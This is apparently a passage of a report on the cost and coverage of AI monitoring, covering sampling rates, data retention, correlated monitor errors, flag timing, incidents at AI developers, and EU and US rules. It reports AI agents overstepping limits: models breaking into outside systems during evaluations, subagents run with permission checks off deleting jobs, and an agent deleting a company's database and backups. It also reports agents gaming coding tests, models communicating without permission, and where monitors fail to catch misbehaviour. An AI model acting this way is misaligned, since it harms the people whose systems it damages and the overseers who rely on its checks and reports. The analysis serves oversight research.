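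The amount of screening can also depend on who the customer is. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is on general release and has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to invited organisations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaces some of the monitoring with a check on the customer, which takes staff time once and adds nothing to the computing bill for each answer.

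Anthropic also learns about strange behaviour in released models from customers who click a thumbs-down button, send an email or post on social media. Anthropic counts this as a form of monitoring. It costs very little and works well when an agent damages a customer's own files, but badly when the customer is causing harm or the agent's mistake is too subtle for the customer to notice.

#### Why retention matters

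Anthropic says that an attempt to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks often consists of many requests that each look harmless, so a monitor has to compare them to see the pattern. It has also caught attackers using a customer's stolen account against that customer, in several cases only by comparing many requests over time.

Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of this user's requests is of a kind three times as common among attackers as among innocent users. After n such requests, if they are independent, the odds that the user is an attacker are about

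3ⁿ / 1,000,000

One request raises the odds to three in a million, too low for anyone to act on. Twelve requests raise them to about one to two, or a chance of roughly one in three, and 15 raise them to 14 to one. A developer that deletes each request immediately can't combine evidence from several requests, however good its monitor is and however much it spends.

Business customers whose contracts forbid the developer from storing transcripts may handle medical records or trade secrets, and a hacker can steal a stored transcript or a court can demand it. A real-time classifier can still block a harmful answer to these customers because it doesn't need to keep the text. But without stored transcripts, the developer can't connect separate requests, investigate an incident or search past traffic for a harm it learns about later.

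Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who now have zero retention. The commentary on its August report suggests that this may cause some customers in highly regulated industries to leave. If they do, the cost of closing the privacy gap will be lost sales rather than a larger computing bill. A 30-day limit would also leave a slow campaign partly hidden, because the monitor could never examine more than a month of it at once.

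When a customer runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer sees none of the traffic and so can't monitor it. The customer can add a monitor, and small safety models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b make this cheap, but a customer who wants harmful answers can leave it out, so cheaper monitoring doesn't close this gap. Developers might close it if they stopped releasing downloadable models, but that would also take away a legitimate way for customers to keep their data private.

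### Which gaps come from cost

Cost is the best explanation for the 25% rate. If the full-context monitor adds 5% to the cost of running the agents when it reads a quarter of their actions, reading every action would add 20%. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million a year, and full coverage would raise the yearly cost of monitoring them from $30 million to $120 million. Anthropic hasn't published its actual overhead, but managers at any company would hesitate over an increase of that size.

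Careful investigation costs far more than routine monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from the agents involved. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. If all that money had been spent on the transcripts, each would have cost about $308 to review, and ten million would cost about $3 billion at the same rate. No developer could examine all its traffic that closely, so developers have to sample or screen it.

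Cost explains the gap in Anthropic's evaluations less well. The company's test machines had live internet access by mistake, and its models broke into the systems of three organisations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticises Anthropic for failing to notice this across 141,006 runs with unintended access. According to a September 2026 letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic said the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its similar failure.

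Anthropic could afford to read these transcripts, since it later searched hundreds of millions, and the price of reading them had not suddenly fallen in July. The company had probably raised its estimate of how much harm it might find and how much it could lose as a result. In the earlier economic model, this is a rise in the expected benefit of oversight. Such a gap in monitoring comes from a company's estimate of its own losses, and cheaper monitors would have narrowed it only if they made checking worthwhile even when nobody expected to find anything.

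#### Engineering faults

The subagent calls were missing because of a software bug, which Anthropic fixed less than 24 hours after METR reported it. A gap fixed that quickly is not evidence that the company was saving on computing. OpenAI's unmonitored custom setups are similar, because someone has to connect each one to the monitor, and covering the last 0.1% of traffic can take a disproportionate amount of work.

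Records can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts because test environments had reset or shut down early. Even if a developer had paid for a monitor to read every transcript, it would have missed that activity. Coverage figures that count only recorded traffic don't account for such gaps.

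Weak engineering and a lack of attention both contributed to another failure, described in the commentary on the August report. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone.

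Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all work on sensitive computers when it published the August report.

#### The contractor chats

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

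The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, which is also what they would have seen if monitoring had been on and there had been no harm to flag.

A budget cut is an unlikely explanation because it would have saved little. If each answer cost 2 cents in computing, the 133 million answers cost $2.66 million. Anthropic's original 2025 classifiers, which added 23.7% to computing costs, would have cost about $630,000 over the eleven months, and the later version, which adds about 1%, about $27,000. If the contractors spent one minute on each exchange and earned $20 an hour, their wages came to $44 million.

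Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 reread these chats. Of the transcripts it flagged, 62 came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety tests. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the safety tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, it could have reread about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming steady traffic, and none from the other ten months. The review also relied on one model, Sonnet 5, to decide what to flag. As far as the published account shows, staff didn't read a random sample of the transcripts it had passed as harmless, so it is uncertain what share of the harmful ones it caught.

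If Anthropic had sent one plainly forbidden request a day through each of its platforms and checked that the classifier refused it, it would have found the fault on the first day. The computing would have cost almost nothing, but someone would have had to list every platform and take responsibility for the results. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, the company raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and said that other undetected faults of the same kind were now more likely.

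## What monitoring a sample misses

Anthropic argues that monitoring a sample will eventually reveal a model that keeps misbehaving. The strength of that argument depends on how many times the model has to misbehave before a monitor catches it. At the lowest sampling rate Anthropic has published, a model would have to misbehave several thousand times before the chance of catching it reached 50%.

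### The chance of catching at least one event

With sampling rate s and recall r, a monitor catches a given harmful event with probability s·r and misses it with probability 1 − s·r. If k events occur and the outcomes are independent, all of them get through with probability (1 − s·r)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s·r)^k

Setting this to one half and solving for k gives ln(0.5) / ln(1 − s·r), the number of events needed for an even chance. The table assumes 90% recall.

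| Sampling rate | Chance of catching a single event | Events for an even chance | Events for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 22.5% | 3 | 12 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 16 | 66 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | about 385 | about 1,660 |
| 0.02% | 0.018% | about 3,850 | about 16,600 |

At a 25% sampling rate, Anthropic's argument holds up well, since an agent that misbehaved a dozen times would almost certainly trigger a flag. At a rate of 0.02%, an agent could misbehave a thousand times and still have an 84% chance of going unnoticed.

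Catching one event is also much easier than catching most of them. At a 5% sampling rate, a monitor would catch about three of 66 events on average. The developer would learn that it had a problem, but would find the other 63 only by searching stored transcripts for similar events.

### When the misses are not independent

The formula assumes that all events are equally likely to be caught. If an agent misbehaves only in software that no monitor covers, s is zero for all of those actions, and further misbehaviour there never makes the agent more likely to be caught.

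A monitor may also miss the same kind of event every time. Suppose that a recall of 90% means the monitor always detects nine kinds of harm out of ten and never detects the tenth. If an agent keeps repeating one kind, picked at random, the chance of catching it is 0.9 × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s is the sampling rate and k is the number of events. This chance never exceeds 90%, however long the agent continues. After 50 events at a 25% sampling rate, the chance that the monitor has caught nothing is about one in ten, compared with about three in a million if its misses were independent.

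*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a monitor's blind spot. Some agents taking a coding test had copied the correct fix from the project's history. When the researchers showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the step routine, and it recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. Because the monitor missed the problem in an action it had read, having it read every transcript instead of a quarter of them would not have helped.

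Adding a second monitor helps less than one might hope, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli counts the number of independent votes in a panel of n models as

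n / (1 + (n − 1)·φ)

where φ (phi) is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. If two monitors with 90% recall had errors this strongly correlated, both would miss about 4.5% of harmful events, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation may be lower for obvious harms, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

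It is unclear how much a developer would gain by using another company's model as the second monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades combining a cheap judge with an expensive one gained little, because both kinds of judge tended to be wrong about the same items.

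### What a random sample measures well

A small random sample can accurately estimate how common a problem is. Its precision depends on how many exchanges the developer checks and hardly at all on how many the service handles. A 0.02% sample of a billion daily exchanges contains 200,000. If 0.1% of all exchanges had some fault, and the checks were accurate, the estimate would fall between about 0.086% and 0.114% on 95% of days. But the same sample would find almost none of the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day in the earlier worked example. At 90% recall, it would catch about one every five or six days.

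*You Get What You Sample* (2026) found this pattern in website security flaws. Small random samples gave accurate estimates for flaws that affected many sites, but rare flaws required larger samples.

#### The rule of three

When reviewers find no harmful cases in a random sample, they can still put an upper limit on how common such cases are. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a developer makes 3,000 random checks and finds no harmful case, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

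On a service with a billion exchanges a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost a million harmful exchanges daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests before a model's release. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The largest test suite Kaur reviewed had 2,100 trials, and a model that gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would have an 81% chance of passing them all.

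The limit is looser if the monitor misses some cases. With 90% recall, 3,000 clean checks support a limit of 1 in 900. Checks from the same conversation also carry less information than checks from different conversations. Suppose the 3,000 checks cover ten messages from each of 300 conversations, and the correlation between results within a conversation is 0.1. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which makes the checks equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. Even with perfect recall, the limit is then roughly 1 in 530.

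False positives can distort an estimate even more than misses. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has a language model label a fresh sample of content every day. If 0.1% of views are of content that breaks a rule, and the model recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. A company that knows the model's recall r and false-positive rate f can correct for this:

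true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

To know r and f, the company needs people to label part of the same sample.

### Finding a widespread failure with 17 audits

When a failure is common, even a very small sample will find it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-written research work and question the staff responsible for them. The staff would have to explain the work without help from an AI. The proposal includes a table of how many audits it takes to find at least one failure:

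| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If staff no longer understood a quarter of the work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of revealing it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest quarterly budget. This holds if auditors choose cases at random and failures are independent. If the failures all came from one team, auditors could miss them by never picking that team, so taking some cases from every team would be safer.

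Such a small sample can be useful because, after a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, and the auditors would look more closely at the rest. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check AI-written work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. Rare failures, though, take many more audits to find. A 99% chance of finding a failure that affects one piece of work in 1,000 would take about 4,600 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors also look for signs of risk when they choose what to examine.

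### Checking risky traffic more often

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of which are harmful. Of the million, 10,000 concern risky subjects such as hacking, and these include 90 of the harmful exchanges. The other ten are among the remaining 990,000. The developer can afford to check 10,000 exchanges a day, and the checks catch 90% of the harmful exchanges they examine.

Now suppose a new kind of harm appears in 500 ordinary exchanges a day. Nobody expects it, so the developer has not counted those exchanges as risky. For simplicity, assume the monitor detects the new harm as reliably as the old ones. The table compares three ways to spend the budget.

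| Plan | Checks on risky exchanges | Checks on ordinary exchanges | Known harms caught a day | Chance of finding the new harm within a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rate everywhere | 100 | 9,900 | 0.9 | almost 100% |
| Mostly risky traffic | 9,000 | 1,000 | 73 | 96% |
| Only risky traffic | 10,000 | 0 | 81 | 0% |

Moving most of the checks to risky traffic catches about 80 times as many known harms at the same cost. Keeping a tenth of the budget for ordinary traffic means catching eight fewer known harms a day, but without those checks the developer would never find the new harm. The 96% figure is optimistic because a monitor often performs worse on harms that nobody has described to it, so people would need to read some of the random sample themselves.

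Pinterest weights its daily sample in a similar way. The chance of picking an item rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, but a small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as weighting by views alone.

Weighted sampling overstates how common a harm is unless the developer divides each finding by its chance of selection. In the example, a harmful exchange from the risky group had a 90% chance of selection, so it counts as 1.1 exchanges, while one from the ordinary group counts as 990. A single finding in ordinary traffic can therefore change the estimate substantially. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate weighting by risk narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but very heavy weighting produced a margin almost three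 times as wide as moderate weighting did.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests before release. It studies how likely the next output is to contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen. A classic estimate of this probability divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of outputs checked. If testers check 10,000 outputs and see 20 kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next output contains a new kind is 0.2%.

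Testers can examine risky tasks more often and still get a valid upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, provided they know how far their selection departs from real use and include some ordinary tasks. They can also let a cheap model do most of the labelling, as long as every true failure has some chance of being checked accurately. In a trial on records of coding agents, one version of this method needed 896 accurate labels, compared with 3,045 for full checking, but had to process almost three times as many sessions. Both figures are for getting the chance of an unseen kind of failure below 10%, which is a lenient target for a deployed agent.

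A developer can also look for unexpected harms by comparing groups of agents. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, points reviewers to actions that are unusually common in one group, such as one model's attempts at a test that several models took. In three trials, reviewers would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 if they had picked actions at random. Hodoscope also revealed an unknown flaw in a coding test. After the test's maintainers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Because the method depends on differences between groups, it would be poor at finding something that every model does equally often.

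### Harm that happens before anyone looks

These calculations cover only whether a developer finds a harm, which may be too late to prevent it. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small software company, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company's service was down for 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent sent a single request to the cloud provider, whose system erased the backups along with the database.

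A system that alerts a person within 30 minutes would have been far too late to prevent the deletion. A monitor would have had to read the request before it ran. A blocking monitor that read a random quarter of such requests would have had a 22.5% chance of stopping this one, and a single miss would have been enough for the deletion to go through. The provider could have protected the backups without any monitor by keeping them where that request could not reach them.

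Harms that repeat give a developer more time. If events continue until someone stops them, the average number up to and including the first catch is 1/(s·r). If events happen λ (lambda) times a day and it takes d days to act on a flag, the total is about

1/(s·r) + λ·d

Suppose a scammer uses an agent to cheat 100 people a day, and the developer samples 5% of the traffic and takes a day to respond. About 122 people lose money. Sampling 25% instead would reduce this to 104, but keeping the 5% rate and responding within an hour would reduce it to 26. For a frequent harm, the developer may therefore gain more from a faster response than from a larger sample.

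Social media moderation also shows that speed matters. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 500,000 removals of illegal content from five platforms in 2024 and simulated how such posts spread. In the simulations, removing a post within hours greatly reduced how many people saw it. Removal after a couple of weeks made almost no difference, and most of the platforms typically took about that long.

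#### Flags within the harm window

Most tests of monitors give full credit for a flag at any point in a transcript. The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives credit only if the first flag falls within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent agrees at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. It later uses the passwords to log in, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes from message 25 through message 68.

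When false alarms were limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the harmful tasks that users had split up, but raised the first flag within the window in only 14–50% of cases. They did much better on instructions hidden in emails and web pages, where the best monitors flagged at least 90% of cases within the window.

Almost all the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early. A blocking monitor that flags too early still stops the agent, so this is less of a problem for preventing harm, but early flags also interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. Many monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent later refused the harmful request. The exact percentages are uncertain because one model wrote all the agents' replies and other models marked where each window opened. Two of those marking models chose the same message as the opening in about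 two thirds of the transcripts that both had marked.

*StepShield* found a similar problem with pattern matching. Its pattern matcher caught 86% of harmful runs, not far behind the language model. But 89% of the language model's correct alarms came within three steps after the agent first did something harmful, compared with only 23% of the pattern matcher's. Flagging each run at a random step would have done just as well as the pattern matcher. On average, the pattern matcher raised its alarm five steps before the agent did anything harmful.

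The monitors in both benchmarks followed the agent's work from start to finish. A monitor that samples individual messages has fewer chances to raise a flag in time. The detection formula gives the chance of a timely flag if k is the number of messages in the harm window. The median window is ten messages for split-up tasks and two for hidden instructions. With 90% recall and a 25% sampling rate, the chance of a timely flag is 92% for a ten-message window and 40% for a two-message one. At a 5% sampling rate, it falls to 37% and 9%. These figures are probably too high, because a monitor that misjudges one message in a plan is likely to misjudge the next.

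### Which harms a sample can handle

Whether sampling is good enough depends on how much damage the developer can accept before the first catch. If each event does damage D and the events continue until a monitor catches one, the total damage averages D/(s·r). Suppose a coding agent sometimes changes a test so that faulty code passes, which wastes $50 of an engineer's time. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the developer would lose about $28,000 on average before the first catch. A large company could reasonably accept that, especially if one correction to the model fixed the problem everywhere.

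If each event did $1 million of damage, the average loss would be $4.4 million even with a 25% sampling rate. Reading everything afterwards would still leave an average loss of $1.1 million, because the first event would always get through. Sampling therefore works for harms that are frequent, individually small and easy for the monitor to recognise. It also works for somewhat larger harms that people can reverse, such as a wrongly edited file with a saved earlier version. To prevent a single severe, irreversible harm, the developer must check every relevant action before it takes effect.

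A developer can hold back only the actions that would be hard to undo while an expensive monitor reads them. Most of what an agent does, such as reading files or drafting text, is easy to undo. If 2% of its actions delete data, move money or send something outside the company, blocking only those takes about a fiftieth as many checks as blocking every action. The developer has to identify these actions correctly, which is hard when an agent can hide a deletion inside a long script. If the developer can identify them, it can check just a sample of most of the remaining actions.

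## Whether incidents, customers and laws restore oversight

A developer may know which actions it should check and still decide that the checks cost more than it would lose without them. It will then add them only under outside pressure, such as a public failure, a customer who threatens to leave or a regulator that can fine it.

### What Anthropic changed after its incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems. Until then, it had mostly reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that during the month it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also built the classifier that blocks escape attempts, extended offline monitoring to most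 internal use of agents, and asked outside testers to monitor every run continuously and end any run where a model left its permitted scope.

The pauses were probably the most burdensome of these measures, because they delayed the company's next models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents.

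Anthropic also searched its old transcripts, first scanning about 141,000 runs with the help of an AI agent and finding three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The outside investigation therefore helped uncover a break-in that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, using the two-stage scan described earlier, and found nothing else as serious.

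Anthropic has not published what the search cost. If Claude could read a transcript for 10 cents, reading the 9.2 million that reached the second stage would have cost $920,000, and reading all 481 million, $48 million. The cheap first scan may therefore have made the search affordable. But reading the original 141,000 runs would have cost only about $14,000 at that price, or $141,000 at $1 each, so cost is a poor explanation for leaving them unread.

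Anthropic was already spending heavily on the security risks it had in mind before it knew of any incident. In early April, it began an effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, two months of the group's work cost $10 million, about 700 times the cost of reading the 141,000 runs at 10 cents each. Anthropic concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

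Something similar happened at OpenAI, where, according to Casar's letter, a team saw its models communicating without permission in late May but nobody escalated the matter. More monitoring would not have helped unless someone had also recognised the importance of what the team had seen.

Incidents show companies where to look, and one company's disclosure can prompt another to check, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. But after an incident, companies tend to search for the same problem again. In the first stage of its search, Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, so it could have cleared a transcript in which a model faked its results without going online.

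### How long the effort lasts

Anthropic always meant the spring effort to be temporary. Each team had strict criteria to meet before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. What they built can outlast their involvement, because a blocking classifier or a better-isolated test environment keeps working at little cost until someone removes it, whereas a company has to pay for human review every month.

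Managers may also become less worried as time passes. Suppose a monitor costs $5 million a year and prevents a kind of incident that would cost the company $50 million. Managers will think the monitor is worth paying for as long as they put the chance of an incident without it above 10% a year. Suppose an incident raises their estimate to 40%, and each year without another one halves it. The estimate falls to 10% after two years and 5% after three, so the monitor then looks like a waste of money. The managers might be wrong, because the monitor may have prevented incidents during those years.

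Facebook's record suggests that some of the increase in oversight after a scandal lasts. The company doubled its safety staff by 2018 after revelations about Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but within a year its staff were planning cuts to hate speech review. Safety spending rose again in 2022, after Frances Haugen's disclosures, and fell in 2023, though Meta had other reasons for both changes.

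Meta had four times as many safety staff in 2023 as before the first scandal, but by 2020 its reviewers had gained no extra time for each post. A scandal can therefore permanently raise an oversight budget without raising the attention each case gets.

### Advertisers and business customers

Advertisers have sometimes forced a platform to hire reviewers. After companies pulled ads from YouTube in 2017 over extremist and disturbing videos, Google promised to have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

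Advertisers had less success with X. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended their advertising on X after a report found ads next to pro-Nazi posts and Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Musk publicly insulted them, and in 2024 X sued a trade group of advertisers. The 100 moderators X promised in January 2024 were mainly for child exploitation cases, and X announced them days before a US Senate hearing on that subject.

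X is an unusual case because Musk controls it and could accept losses that most shareholders would not. X had also loosened its policy on hateful posts, so advertisers had to persuade Musk both to change that policy and to pay for more review.

Most AI developers depend on subscriptions and business contracts, so advertisers have little influence over them. This may change at OpenAI, which has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Even then, advertisers can't read other people's private chatbot conversations to see what appears beside their ads, whereas they can find their ads beside hateful posts by scrolling through X.

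Business customers have more reason to pay for monitoring when an agent works on their own files. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on AI agents and estimates a 5% chance each year that one will do $5 million of damage to its systems. It should be willing to pay up to $250,000 a year, or 2.5% of its bill, for a monitor that prevents this. That would cover a monitor that adds 1% to computing costs, but not one that adds 25%. The company would pay nothing extra for a monitor that protects only strangers.

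There is little public evidence on what business customers pay for monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that market forces can improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, gives no figures and mostly describes recruits. Business customers who insist on zero data retention also create pressure against monitoring.

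### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month. These services must assess the serious risks they create, reduce them, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

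Very large platforms must also publish reports on their moderation at least every six months, according to the European Commission. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires them to state how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications and training those people have, and how accurate their moderation is.

These figures let outsiders see gaps that platforms used to keep private. INACH, a network of groups that campaign against online hate, reviewed the reports and listed 1,524 TikTok moderators for English, 17 for Estonian and 15 for Danish. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Denmark about 6 million, so Estonia has roughly five times as many moderators per person as Denmark. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies' figures and found that the smaller platforms left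 millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language.

A platform that reports 15 Danish moderators has met its duty to report, because the Digital Services Act sets no minimum number. The Act's duty to reduce risks is stricter. In December 2026, the European Commission concluded that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, which users in the EU had seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Its suggested remedies included "adequate training and resources to human reviewers". Meta can contest this preliminary finding, but it shows how a regulator could use a general duty to demand more review.

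The fines so far have been modest for companies of this size. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. In July 2026, it fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that this was the largest fine under the Act at the time.

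A fine can also lead to further supervision. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu agreed to examine the limits of its moderation and to use "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Meta's 2023 revenue was about $135 billion, so the maximum fine would have been about $8.1 billion. Cutting $1 billion a year from safety would save Meta money unless it raised the yearly chance of a maximum fine by more than 12 percentage points. The cut would save money even if it made a fine the size of AliExpress's certain. Orders to change its practices, or a series of fines, could cost Meta more.

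ChatGPT now falls under the Act too. The European Commission designated it as a search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might also count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. If the duty applied only to web searches, it would do little to increase oversight of chats or agents.

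The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

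These articles contain a good deal about the quality of oversight but very little about its amount. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of decisions to review. The main exception is that when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions.

The duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside both articles.

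### What American law requires

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, lets each developer choose its own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design the practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The law doesn't require a developer to promise to monitor all its agents, though a developer that makes this promise must keep it. The developer can also weaken its published framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas in the earlier example of 1,000 researchers using agents, a company could save $90 million a year by monitoring a quarter of their actions instead of all of them.

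*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares such promises by scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. A high score would show that a company had promised a lot, but not how much its monitors catch.

Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The state Senate passed this requirement, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, but the House version of the bill omits it. As of early December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on a final text, and the bill lapses if they don't agree by January 5.

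In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with stricter requirements. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks whenever they began to train an advanced model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.

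Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One of the academics Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any regulation, while another thinks some Republicans may now support it.

Mandatory testing also requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework in which a US government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI had the staff to finish only 12 evaluations, eight of the 20 models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. A cut to CAISI's budget would raise that number even if the law stayed the same.

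| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Whether it sets an amount or quality of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, reporting | Publish moderator numbers, training and accuracy | No |
| Digital Services Act, risk reduction | Take effective measures against serious risks | Quality, as judged by the Commission |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Let competent people override and stop high-risk systems | Quality, plus two reviewers for biometric matches |
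| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Only what the developer writes into it |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside tests, evaluators inside companies, power to block | Depends on the standards that testers apply |

### Cheap compliance and how to audit it

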